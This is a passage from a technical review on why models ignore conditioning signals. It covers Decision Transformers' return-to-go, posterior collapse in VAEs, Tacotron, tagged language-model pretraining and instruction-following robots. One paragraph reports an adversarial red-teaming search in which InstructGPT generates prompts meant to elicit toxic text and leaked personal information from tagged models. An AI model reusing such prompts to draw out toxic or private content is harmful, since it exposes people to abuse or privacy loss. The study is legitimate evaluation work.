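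*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the EDT as a way to reduce "harmful context anchoring", in which a long history keeps the model tied to poor past behaviour. The experiments are consistent with that reading, but they measure scores, not whether a DT's actions resemble a weak policy's when its history comes from that policy.

### Evidence that transformers infer skill

A transformer can learn to predict a return from the history. Chen and colleagues trained a version of DT on Key-to-Door to predict the RTGs as well as the actions. Its estimate of the chance of success changed during the episode in response to events such as picking up the key. But the same random policy produced every recording, so the model learned to track events in the episode rather than to identify the policy.

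Better evidence that a model can infer who is acting comes from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million human games, written as lists of moves without the players' ratings. Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activations, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. For the larger model, the probe was right 90.5% of the time on new games. The same kind of probe reached only 69.3% on an untrained network, so training had made information about skill much easier to extract.

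A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Karvonen therefore also changed the model's activations. He computed a "skill vector", the difference between the average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players. He then added or subtracted this vector while the model played 5,000 games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. In half of the tests, each game began with 20 random moves.

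| Start of the game | Win rate, unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

After the random opening, the model played much worse. Karvonen suggests that it predicted the kind of moves weak players would make. The probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Adding the skill vector recovered half of the lost win rate, so the model could still play considerably better than it did. Policy inference in a DT would look similar, with a poor history leading to poor actions even though the network is capable of better ones.

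The other half of the loss may arise because twenty random moves produce positions unlike those in human games, which a model might play badly whatever it infers about the players. The model could also infer low skill from the strange position alone, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the earlier steps from that of the current state. Karvonen's models have no conditioning token, so the results don't show whether a request for strong play would have overcome the bad opening.

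### Putting history and target in conflict

The most direct test would pair a weak policy's history with a high target, and a strong policy's history with a low target. A researcher could train a DT on the Medium-Expert data, where both policies are known, then choose a state that both policies visit and have the DT predict an action there for each of the four combinations of history and target. The current state has to stay the same because it may reveal the policy on its own. The researcher would also shift all the RTGs in the window by the same amount, so that the differences between them still match the recorded rewards.

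The outcome is easy to measure if the two policies act differently in the chosen state. A DT that follows its target would act like the expert whenever the target is high, while one that follows the earlier steps would do so whenever the expert produced those steps. If the action depends only on the current state, all four predictions would be nearly the same.

A model can be right to follow the history. In the earlier example of two policies and a tag, the tag outweighs one contrary move but not two. A network that expects another contrary move after only one is therefore giving the tag too little weight, but the same prediction after two is correct. A test should vary the length of the conflicting history and compare the model's prediction with the best possible one at each length.

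This comparison could show that the network underuses the return-to-go (RTG) token, but not why. To test whether tokens compete for attention, the researcher could add earlier steps in which both policies act alike. These steps take up as much of the context window as informative steps but contain little evidence about the policy. If they weaken the response to the RTG token just as much, competition for attention is the better explanation.

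Letting each episode continue after the first prediction would also help. An agent that starts with a weak history and a high target adds its own actions to the window. If the target improves even a few of them, the history begins to look like that of a better policy, and the agent may recover. If the agent follows the weak history at first instead of the target, its own poor actions may keep it playing badly after the original history has left the window.

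Researchers have run parts of this test on chess models. Karvonen changed the history but used no token. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a chess model that takes a skill level as an input. It varies only the skill level, across 11 settings, while keeping the board positions fixed, and uses probes to measure how well the model's activations encode chess concepts. Chess would also suit the full test, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. Chen, Kim, Emmons, Wu and their colleagues don't report such a test for their models, and it is unclear whether anyone else has run it on a DT.

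## How close is the parallel with posterior collapse?

Researchers had studied a similar failure in variational autoencoders (VAEs) for several years before anyone built a Decision Transformer (DT). A VAE is supposed to summarise each training example in a hidden code and use the code to reconstruct the example. Sometimes it learns to reconstruct the example without the code, which is called posterior collapse. Researchers have studied the causes of posterior collapse more closely than those of an ignored return-to-go (RTG). Some of their explanations also apply to the RTG, but others depend on a penalty that the RTG doesn't have.

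### The variational autoencoder and its objective

A VAE has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. For each training example $x$, such as a sentence, the encoder produces a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over possible codes $z$. The code is a latent variable, meaning that it isn't in the dataset. The decoder receives a code drawn from this distribution and assigns a probability $p(x \mid z)$ to the example. To generate a new example, the user draws a code from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior, and runs the decoder on it without using the encoder.

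Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this example is from the prior and is zero only when the two are equal. Without this penalty, the encoder could place every sentence in a region that the prior never reaches, and codes drawn from the prior would then produce nonsense. The objective is never higher than $\log p(x)$, the log probability that the whole model gives the example, so people call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

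The penalty works as a charge for information. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, split its average over the data into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z))\right] = I_q(x; z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z) \,\|\, p(z))$$

The term $I_q(x;z)$ is the information the code carries about the example, and $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. The last term can't be negative, so the KL penalty is at least as large as the information in the code.

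He et al. define posterior collapse as $q(z \mid x) = p(z \mid x) = p(z)$ for every example. Here $p(z \mid x)$ is the true posterior, the distribution over codes that the decoder and prior imply given $x$. In a collapsed VAE, the encoder puts no information about $x$ into the code, and the decoder's output doesn't depend on the code. Collapse can also be partial, with some components of the code still in use.

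### Why a strong decoder invites collapse

A simple image decoder predicts each pixel from the code alone, so any pattern that links the pixels has to pass through the code. An autoregressive decoder also receives the earlier part of the example:

$$p(x \mid z) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, z)$$

A DT or a language model makes predictions in the same way, with the conditioning token in place of $z$. Any distribution over sequences can be written as a product of next-item predictions, each conditioned on the earlier items, so a powerful enough decoder can match the data without $z$.

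Many researchers had blamed collapse on the difficulty of training. Early on, the code says little about the example, and the encoder can avoid the penalty by copying the prior. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argued that perfect training wouldn't solve the problem. The average of $-\mathcal{L}$ over the data is at least

$$H(\text{data}) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z \mid x))\right]$$

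A decoder that models the data perfectly without $z$ can bring the expected negative ELBO down to $H(\text{data})$, its lowest possible value, because the true posterior then equals the prior and the encoder can easily match it. If the decoder uses $z$, the true posterior becomes a complicated distribution that a real encoder only approximates, and the mismatch increases the negative ELBO.

In the earlier example of two policies and a tag, suppose a VAE learns from the same recordings of moves without seeing the tags, and its code could hold the information that the tag held. Over a long recording, that information improves the predictions by about 0.49 nats in total. Storing it adds a KL penalty of at least the same size, so the VAE cannot lower its total loss by using the code. A DT would get the same improvement without a penalty.

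Chen, Kingma and colleagues argue that the code tends to carry only the information that the decoder can't predict from the context it already has. They use this to design image decoders that see only a small window of neighbouring pixels. The window is enough to predict texture but not the shape of an object, so the code has to carry the shape. They add that this tendency holds only if training optimises the objective well.

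Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs*, make a similar break-even argument for models with a separate code at each step. They suggest that the balance changes if a code helps to predict several later steps, because its information is penalised once but used repeatedly. That can help a limited decoder. With a perfect decoder, however, the total benefit is still no greater than the penalty, as in the two-policy example. When Razavi and colleagues trained image models with encoders built to describe what comes next, and took no other measure against collapse, the penalty fell below $10^{-8}$ bits per dimension within a few thousand training steps and never recovered.

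### An encoder that can't keep up

He and colleagues looked for the cause in the order of events during training. They started from another way of writing the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log p(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\right)$$

At the start of training, the code and the example are almost unrelated for both the encoder and the decoder. The term $\log p(x)$ can push the decoder to begin using the code, which moves the true posterior away from the prior. If the encoder's updates lag behind, its codes are still almost unrelated to the example, and the divergence between its distribution and the true posterior grows. The decoder can reduce this divergence by ignoring the code again. Once it does, gradient training makes no further progress, even if a better solution exists.

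They observed this in artificial sequences of ten symbols generated from a hidden variable. They trained a VAE whose code was a single number and, for 500 sequences, plotted the average code under the true posterior against the average under the encoder. Both averages began at zero for every sequence. The true posterior's averages then spread out while the encoder's stayed near zero, and by the end of training the true posterior's had returned to zero as well.

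Their remedy is to update the encoder until it stops improving before each update of the decoder. They repeat this until the information in the code stops rising, usually within five passes through the data, and then train normally. They tested it on texts from Yahoo and Yelp, using a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, an older type of sequence model, as the decoder. The table also includes two common remedies that change the penalty's weight. KL annealing raises the weight from a low value to one, here over the first ten passes. The other keeps the weight at 0.2 throughout. The loss is the estimated negative log probability per text, and all figures are in nats.

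| Model | Yahoo: loss | KL penalty | Information in code | Yelp: loss | KL penalty | Information in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without a code | 328.0 | | | 358.1 | | |
| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 358.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VAE with annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 357.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VAE with weight 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 | 3.3 | 360.7 | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| Extra encoder training | 328.2 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 356.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
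| Extra encoder training and annealing | 326.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 355.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The ordinary VAE collapsed completely on both datasets, with or without annealing. Extra encoder training prevented collapse without changing the model or its objective, so collapse wasn't the only possible solution. The lower weight also kept the code in use, but predictions were worse than those of the LSTM without a code. With this weight, the penalty on Yahoo was 19.1 nats although the code carried only 3.3 nats of information, so the penalty can be large even when the code carries little information.

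The net gain from using the code was tiny. *Learning to Drop Out* (Miladinović, Shridhar and colleagues, 2022) gives the full objective for the model in the last row as a loss of 328.4 nats on Yahoo and 357.2 on Yelp. Subtracting the penalty shows that the code improved reconstruction by 5.9 nats on Yahoo compared with the collapsed VAE with annealing, for a penalty of 5.7. On Yelp the improvement was 4.5 and the penalty 3.8. The theory predicts that the two would be equal for a perfect decoder, and they are close here even though an LSTM is not one. The lagging-encoder account is therefore compatible with the argument about the penalty, because small events early in training can decide whether the model learns to use the code when using it and ignoring it are almost equally good.

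### Collapse without a strong decoder

Neither explanation covers every case, because VAEs with simple decoders collapse too. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studies a VAE that can be solved exactly. Its decoder computes $Wz + \mu$ and adds random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each component, so it has no earlier outputs to rely on.

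Suppose the data have variance $\lambda$ in some direction and the noise variance is fixed at $\sigma^2$. The best squared weight for a code component that describes this direction is $\lambda - \sigma^2$, or zero if the noise variance is larger than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 4$, the squared weight is 3 when $\sigma^2 = 1$ and zero when $\sigma^2 = 5$. In the second case the component has collapsed, because noise alone can account for all the variation in that direction.

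Lucas and colleagues showed that this collapse happens even when training maximises the exact likelihood $\log p(x)$, which has no KL penalty, and that the ELBO adds no further local maxima in the linear case. The encoder's distribution can also match the true posterior exactly, so collapse doesn't require a lagging encoder. If the model learns $\sigma^2$ along with the weights, the collapsed solutions stop being local maxima and training can escape them.

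Deeper networks avoided collapse less reliably. The VAEs tested had 200 code components and were trained on images of handwritten digits. A component counted as collapsed if its penalty was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images. With the noise variance fixed at 10, about 90% of the components collapsed. At 1, a common default in public code, 27% did, and at 0.01 none did. When the network learned the variance from a starting value of 10, the variance ended at 1.3, but 74% of the components still collapsed. The best value of the objective came from a network that learned the variance from a starting value of 1. In that network 48% of the components collapsed, so the model that fitted the data best used far fewer components than some of the others.

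This explanation doesn't apply to an RTG in the same way. A DT for continuous actions minimises squared error, which corresponds to assuming noise of a fixed variance. But in a linear regression on an observed input, the noise variance doesn't affect the best weight, which is nonzero whenever the input improves the prediction at all. The threshold exists for a latent code because the model has to infer the code from the data.

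### Speech that loses its text

Tacotron, a speech synthesiser, is a closer match for the DT because its condition comes with the data. It converts text into a series of frames, each describing a few milliseconds of sound. During training, it predicts each frame from the text and the true earlier frames (teacher forcing). Tacotron usually produces natural speech, but it sometimes skips words, repeats them or stops early.

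Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Mutual Information for Tacotron*, attribute these errors to the preference that Chen, Kingma and colleagues had described. Neighbouring frames are so similar that the model can get a low training error by nearly copying the previous one. For example, a speech sound lasting 100 milliseconds spans eight frames of 12.5 milliseconds, so it continues into the next frame seven times before it changes. The text matters most at these changes, which contribute little to the training loss but determine whether the listener hears the right word. The return-to-go in a Decision Transformer can likewise have little effect on the loss but matter a lot to the user.

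The parallel that Liu and colleagues draw between Tacotron and the VAE is looser than their mathematics suggests. They treat the output of Tacotron's attention, which selects the part of the text to read next, as a latent variable, and argue that the model avoids the extra penalty for making it meaningful. But they also observe that the KL penalty disappears if the encoder's distribution serves as the prior, and that a deterministic attention output then gives Tacotron's ordinary training objective. The remaining penalty, for the mismatch between encoder and true posterior, also vanishes for a deterministic output, since seeing the next frame can't change a quantity that is already fixed. Tacotron's training objective therefore doesn't penalize it for using the text. Tacotron still resembles a collapsing VAE in that it predicts each output mostly from earlier ones.

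Several of Tacotron's design choices make copying harder. The model can predict several frames per step, so it receives only one true frame in every two or five, and it randomly blanks out parts of that frame. Liu and colleagues measured the average distance between the frame the model receives and the frame it must predict, after scaling. With frames 12.5 milliseconds apart, the distance was 0.374 at one frame per step and 0.751 at five. The larger gap forces the model to rely more on the text, but earlier work had found that speech sounds better with two frames per step than with five.

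They therefore kept two frames per step and added a term that rewards mutual information between the text $t$ and the predicted sound $\tilde{x}$. A second network, the recogniser, tries to read the text back from the sound. If it gives the text a probability of $q(t \mid \tilde{x})$, then

$$I(\tilde{x}; t) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(t \mid \tilde{x})\right] + H(t)$$

The entropy of the text, $H(t)$, is fixed, so making the text easier to recognise raises a lower bound on the mutual information. The full training loss is

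$$|x_{\text{mel}} - \tilde{x}_{\text{mel}}| + |x_{\text{lin}} - \tilde{x}_{\text{lin}}| + \text{CE}_{\text{stop}} + \lambda\, \text{CTC}(t, \tilde{x}_{\text{mel}})$$

The first two terms compare the predicted and recorded sound in two representations of its frequencies, and the third trains the model to stop at the right time. The last term is a standard loss for speech recognition, with a weight $\lambda$ of 1. The two networks train together.

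The table gives the share of sentences with an error.

| Training | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Two frames per step | 16% | 17% |
| The same, with 20% of the input frames dropped | 15% | 12% |
| The same, with the recogniser but no dropped frames | 10% | 5% |
| The same, with both | 5% | 4% |
| Five frames per step, with neither | 10% | 7% |

The recogniser reduced errors from 16% to 10% in English and from 17% to 5% in Mandarin, and listeners rated the sound quality of correctly spoken sentences about the same with and without it. The listening test used 100 sentences. If the error rates were also measured on 100 sentences, the English improvement could be due to chance, but the Mandarin one is unlikely to be.

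The errors are only indirect evidence that the model neglected its text. A model that used the text but lost its place in it could also skip or repeat words, and the recogniser would count those as errors too. The study did not include a test that changed the text while keeping the earlier frames fixed, which would be the equivalent of changing the RTG while keeping the history fixed.

### When the condition wins

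A conditional VAE takes both a condition and a latent code, and its decoder can learn to ignore the code rather than the condition. A model that predicts how a person will move next, for instance, can take the movements so far as its condition and use the code to choose among several possible continuations. But a recording contains only one continuation of each movement. If the condition nearly determines that continuation in the training data, the code can add almost no information, and it still carries a KL penalty. A capable decoder can then predict well from the condition alone, and different codes will produce nearly the same movement.

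*Deep Sequence Learning for Video Anticipation* (Aliakbarian, 2020) proposes a conditional VAE for settings where the conditioning signal is strong, the decoder is expressive and only one outcome is recorded per condition. The usual approach concatenates the condition and the random code, so each always occupies the same positions and the decoder can learn to ignore the code's positions. Aliakbarian's model instead mixes the two vectors at positions it chooses at random for each training batch, which makes the code harder to separate from the condition.

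In the motion model, the condition is the past, and it makes the latent code redundant, whereas in a DT the past makes the condition redundant. Which input the model ignores depends less on which one is called the "condition" than on which one already predicts the output.

### What the two problems share

| | VAE with an autoregressive decoder | Tacotron | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
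| Ignored variable | The latent code | The text | The RTG |
| Substitute | Earlier words or pixels | Earlier sound frames | The history |
| Cost of using the variable | A KL penalty at least as large as the information it carries | None | None |
| Is it optimal to ignore the variable? | Yes, if the decoder can model the data without it | No, because earlier frames don't determine the next word | Only where the RTG adds nothing to the history |
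| Remedies | Weaken the decoder's context, change the KL term or train the encoder more | Weaken the link between frames or add a recogniser | Weakening the history or adding a mutual-information term could work; changes to the KL term can't |

The main difference is that a VAE learns its latent code and incurs a KL penalty for using it, whereas a DT's RTG comes from the data and carries no such penalty. Even an ideal VAE may ignore a code that would have helped its predictions, because the improvement would be smaller than the penalty. That argument doesn't apply to the DT, since an ideal DT would use its RTG wherever it improves the prediction, however slightly.

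The argument about redundancy does transfer. Miladinović and colleagues describe collapse as each word being nearly independent of the code once the earlier words are known, which makes the code "essentially redundant". The same description fits a redundant RTG, with the action in place of the word and the RTG in place of the code. In a DT, however, only the limits of data and training can explain why the model forgoes the last small gain from using the RTG.

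Those limits only broadly resemble the lagging-encoder account. In both cases, a model can settle early on a solution that ignores one input. But a DT has no encoder that could lag, so training the encoder harder isn't an option.

Posterior collapse in a VAE is also harder to reverse than a DT's failure to use its RTG. A collapsed encoder no longer puts any information into the code, so retraining the decoder alone would not help. The RTG still contains the same return after a DT has learned to ignore it, so further training could in principle teach the network to use it. But collapse is easier to notice, because the KL penalty falls to zero during training, while nothing in the DT's loss shows that the network is ignoring the RTG.

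### Remedies that carry over

Weakening the decoder's context doesn't depend on the KL penalty, so it can work for both kinds of model. Word dropout, a common version for text, hides some of the earlier words from the decoder during training. Miladinović and colleagues showed that hiding the previous word with probability $d_i$ subtracts this amount from the objective, on average:

$$d_i \log \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{i-1}, x_{<i-1}, z)}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i-1}, z)}$$

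The logarithm measures how much the previous word helps predict the next one, given the earlier words and the code. The model can reduce the loss by getting that information from elsewhere, including the code. Some words are much more informative than others, so a second network, an adversary, was also trained to pick the words whose removal hurts the decoder most.

| Training | Yahoo: perplexity | Information in code (nats) | Yelp: perplexity | Information in code (nats) |
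|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 60.30 | 3.1 | 40.1 | 1.0 |
| Random word dropout | 59.55 | 13.6 | 38.5 | 4.9 |
| Adversarial word dropout | 59.05 | 13.6 | 38.2 | 5.8 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each word, so lower is better. Dropout put far more information into the code and slightly improved the predictions. Most of the benefit came from hiding words itself, and the adversary added a little more.

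For a DT, the equivalent is to hide earlier states and actions. In the two-policy example, hiding five moves to the right restores the tag's full value of 0.29 nats, so the network would get a strong signal to learn what the tag means. But a network that can tell whether its history is complete may still ignore the tag when all five moves are visible, because the best prediction in that case hasn't changed. The user might have to hide the history at test time too, and would then lose whatever else it contributes. Hiding earlier steps also doesn't help if the current state reveals the policy.

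A mutual-information term could also be added to a DT's loss. A recogniser would try to predict the target return from the DT's predicted actions, and the loss would be higher if those actions were the same for every target. Liu and colleagues worried that their model might pass the text to the recogniser in some unnatural form inside the sound, so they added a layer to mix the two kinds of information. A DT could likewise encode the target in a tiny change of torque that the recogniser detects but that doesn't affect the robot's return. The term would also conflict with the rest of the loss. Tacotron's recordings depend on the text throughout, but after a long history a DT's recorded actions may hardly depend on the RTG. Making the predicted actions depend on it would then make the DT worse at predicting its data.

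A third remedy, training the model on its own outputs, would transfer to a DT only with a simulator or a learned model of the environment. Havrylov and Titov (2020), in *Preventing Posterior Collapse with Levenshtein Variational Autoencoder*, let the decoder write a sentence and train it at each step towards the next word that would bring the result closest to the original, counting inserted, deleted and replaced words. In their example, if the original is "this pizza is very good" and the decoder has begun with "the", both "this" and "pizza" are acceptable next words. A decoder that ignores the code can't predict either, because its own words contain no hint of the original, so ignoring the code increases its training loss. A DT would need the simulator or learned model because its history also contains states, and a fixed dataset doesn't show which states would have followed the model's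 own actions.

### Remedies that do not

A DT's loss has no KL penalty, so KL annealing can't be applied to it. Annealing is also unreliable in VAEs. It failed on Yahoo and Yelp, and when Razavi and colleagues tried many annealing schedules on small images, the code collapsed each time as the KL weight approached one. The nearest equivalent for a DT would be to weaken the context by hiding the history at first and revealing it gradually. The VAE results are a reason to check whether the effect lasts once the whole history is restored.

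Razavi and colleagues instead made a penalty of zero impossible. In their δ-VAE, the prior gives each step a code that resembles the one before, with correlation $\alpha$, while the encoder chooses the codes for different steps independently. Independent codes can't have the same distribution as correlated ones, so for $n$ steps and codes with several components the penalty is always at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left[(n-2)\ln(1+\alpha_k^2) - \ln(1-\alpha_k^2)\right]$$

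The text model used two components, with correlations of 0.2 and 0.4, which gives a minimum penalty of about 0.09 nats per token in a long text. The trained model's penalty was 0.2 nats per token, more than twice the minimum. It predicted text slightly worse than the same kind of network without codes, with a loss of at most 3.61 nats per token compared with 3.55.

A minimum rate helps a δ-VAE because the loss includes that rate even when the code carries no information, so storing information adds less to the loss than it otherwise would. A DT's loss has no such penalty on the RTG. The δ-VAE's encoder can also learn to store information the decoder lacks, such as information about later words. The recorded rewards fix the content of an RTG, so training a DT can't replace that content with something the history doesn't already reveal.

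## Do control tokens and instructions in other models suffer the same fate?

If a Decision Transformer (DT) ignores its return-to-go (RTG) because the RTG is redundant, a model should also ignore any other conditioning token that it can infer from its remaining inputs, and use the token when it can't. Both predictions can be checked in language models with quality tags and in robots that follow written instructions.

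### Tags in front of text

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, on text from Wikipedia, Reddit, Amazon reviews and other sources. They cut the text into pieces of 256 or 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and put a code for the source in front of each piece. The model learned to predict each token from the code and the earlier tokens, much as a DT predicts actions from the RTG and the history.

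In the paper's examples, changing the code changes the generated text. After the prompt "A knife", the code for horror stories leads to a scream and a spider, and the code for reviews leads to a customer's praise and a rating of 4.0. But a two-word prompt contains little information about the source, so the code can add a lot. These examples don't show whether the code would still matter after a page of text.

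Keskar and colleagues point out that their model, CTRL, can estimate which source most likely produced a text. Bayes' rule turns the probability of the text under each source's control code into the probability of each code given the text. If one code has nearly all the probability after 50 words, the code can add little to the prediction of the next word. A researcher could repeat the calculation for longer and longer openings to find where the code becomes redundant.

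Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used tags for quality and compared their method to the DT. They trained a small language model on 3.3 billion tokens, putting a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence according to a classifier's toxicity score. To generate text, they gave the model one "good" tag and blocked it from producing more tags. Its text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for the same kind of network trained without tags. A model that ignored the tag would have reproduced the mixture in the data and scored close to 0.0141, so this model used the tag.

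The tag's effect lasted for texts of up to 128 tokens, but the tag may not have caused all of it, because a clean first sentence also made further clean text more likely. A DT that starts badly may keep playing badly for the same reason.

Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each sentence, or each line of code, worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. One possible explanation is that a document's tag becomes redundant once the model can infer the document's quality from the text, often by the second paragraph, whereas a sentence's tag describes words the model hasn't yet processed. The finer tags are also more accurate and closer to the words they describe, which could help even if redundancy played no part.

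### When the prompt contradicts the tag

A user can combine a "good" tag with a prompt that normally leads to bad text. Korbak and colleagues had another language model, InstructGPT, search for such prompts over ten rounds, using the most successful earlier prompts as examples. By the end, the average scores for toxicity and for leaked personal information were still up to ten times lower with tags than without, but the scores had kept rising without clearly levelling off.

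The prompts that drew out the most toxic text were insults. The worst one for the ordinary model produced an average toxicity score of 0.96, and the worst one for the tagged model produced 0.16, so the tag still had a strong effect. The tagged model did worse on personal information, where its worst prompt scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary model. That prompt was a list of five made-up email addresses. The score counts items of personal information per character, so 0.058 means about one item every 17 characters. At that rate, the model was probably just continuing the list.

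This fits the idea that a strong pattern in the context can outweigh a tag. But the comparison is loose because InstructGPT searched for prompts separately for each model. The training data also contain few lists of addresses with a "good" tag, so they hardly determine how the model should respond to one. The same problem arises with a DT when the user asks for a return that conflicts with the history.

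Context can also make a label less useful without contradicting it. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) trained models on a question followed by a worse answer labelled "Bad" and a better answer labelled "Good". The two answers are often similar, so the model can predict much of the second by copying the first, and the label "Good" matters only where the answers differ. To discourage copying, the researchers randomly hid between 0% and 5% of the earlier tokens during training.

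Such light masking can disrupt word-for-word copying but leaves nearly all of the earlier answer visible: if 2.5% of tokens are masked on average, a 40-token answer loses about one. In a test on summaries, human judges preferred this method to ordinary training with a feedback label in 42.3% of comparisons, preferred the ordinary method in 29.6% and called the rest ties. The test doesn't separate the effect of masking from the effect of training on pairs of answers, which only the new method did.

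### A tag that takes over from the text

A tag can also make a model worse at learning from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with artificial sentences, so they knew exactly what each tag meant. Every sentence begins as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, so the finished sentence has between 32 and 243 symbols. Each round has two possible sets of rules, and a tag records which set that round used. The five tags together identify one of 32 grammars.

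Higuchi and colleagues trained four kinds of model, with zero, one, three or five tags on half of the sentences and blanks in place of tags on the other half. The models learned to use the tags, since they predicted the next symbol much better when given tags at test time. Without tags, all four kinds predicted almost equally well, with losses at position 50 ranging from 0.7479 to 0.7484.

The models differed much more when they completed a sentence without tags. The table shows how often the completed sentence obeyed the rules.

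| Tags in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

To explain this, Higuchi and colleagues split the prediction of a continuation $y$ from a prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\, p(j \mid x)$$

Training with tags $j$ helps the model learn what follows under known rules, $p(y \mid x, j)$, but gives it less practice at working out the rules from the text, $p(j \mid x)$. Linear probes on the models' activations supported this. After five symbols, the probes could identify the rules no better than chance in models trained with three or five tags. By 50 or 100 symbols, those models had largely caught up with the one trained without tags.

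Here the model relies on the token instead of the history, so it has no good substitute when the token is missing. This is the reverse of what can happen in a DT.

The benefit for long prompts is less certain than the harm for short ones. With 50 symbols, one or three tags improved accuracy by two or three points, about as much as scores varied between runs, and five tags didn't improve it at all. The harm may be smaller than it looks. With a one-symbol prompt, models trained with one tag averaged 20% with a spread of 40 points. Five runs would give exactly those figures if one succeeded on every sentence and the others on none. The models may therefore have produced only a few different completions for very short prompts.

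### Robots that can see the task

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and predicts a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a network that already handles images and text, then train it on recorded demonstrations. The instruction is the conditioning token, and the images can serve as the history. If scenes with a cabinet always come with the instruction to open it, the model can predict the movements from the images alone.

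Lian and colleagues tested whether the image makes the instruction redundant by training the same kind of network with and without instructions. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Test | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 44.7% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |
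| SimplerEnv | Near 0% | 55.2% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long sets, each scene belongs to one task, but in the Goal set, the same objects appear in several tasks, so the robot can't tell from the scene whether to put a bowl in the drawer or on the stove. Without instructions, it succeeded on the Goal set about as often as a policy that guesses among ten equally likely tasks. This strongly supports the redundancy explanation, because the value of the instruction depends on how many tasks share a scene.

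Lian and colleagues' results don't establish their further conclusion that standard models often ignore their instructions, because training a network without instructions tests only whether they are replaceable. On LIBERO Goal, the ordinary network could not have reached 97.4% without using them. On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes that look different from the training videos, the ordinary network scored 55.2%, while the network trained without instructions scored near zero. Lian and colleagues take the near-zero score as evidence of a visual shortcut. But both networks were trained on the same videos, so the ordinary one probably relied on the instruction for something that the image didn't provide.

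### Keeping the instruction and changing the image

A more direct test is to give a trained model an image and an instruction that disagree. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *LA4VLA* with a billion-parameter model trained on short movements, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. They kept the instruction and the robot's state fixed and changed only the image, with 100 cases for each condition.

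The robot's predicted movement went in the instructed direction in 98% of cases with the original image, 63% with no image, and 66% with another image from the same scene that did not belong to the instruction. When the image came from a recording of the opposite movement, the figure fell to 35%, so the prediction followed the direction suggested by the image about two-thirds of the time.

The last condition is like keeping an image and reversing its instruction, except that the robot's state no longer matches the image. It resembles the test that would pair a DT's weak history with a high target. The mismatch may have caused some of the errors, but on its own it should bring the result close to 50%, and 35% is clearly below that. The instruction still had some influence, since 63% and 66% are above what random choice would usually give in 100 cases.

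The 98% is weak evidence that the model had learned the language, because opposite instructions came with different images in training. The model could therefore have chosen the right direction from either the instruction or the image. Lin and colleagues tested only one model, on very short movements, and a model trained on scenes with several possible tasks might behave differently.

### Does one instruction per recording cause the problem?

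Several of these researchers blame an imbalance in the data. Xu and colleagues (2025) note that a recording with $T$ frames has $T$ image-action pairs but only one instruction, which they argue leads models to learn from the images and neglect the language. Lin and colleagues add that a model may receive hundreds of image tokens for each frame, often ten to a hundred times the number for the instruction.

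The imbalance can't be sufficient, because recordings in LIBERO Goal also pair many frames with one instruction, and the ordinary network still learned to follow the instruction. An instruction repeated across many frames is still informative if the scene allows two tasks, because the network needs it to choose between them.

Imbalance could still make a useful instruction harder to learn, just as states and actions might compete with RTGs for attention. Many frames also show the robot partway through a task. Once the gripper is above the drawer, the image may be enough to predict the next movement, so the instruction matters only in the few frames before that. The average training loss would then give little weight to those frames.

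### Training the robot to use its instruction

LangForce, the remedy that Lian and colleagues propose, starts from an identity:

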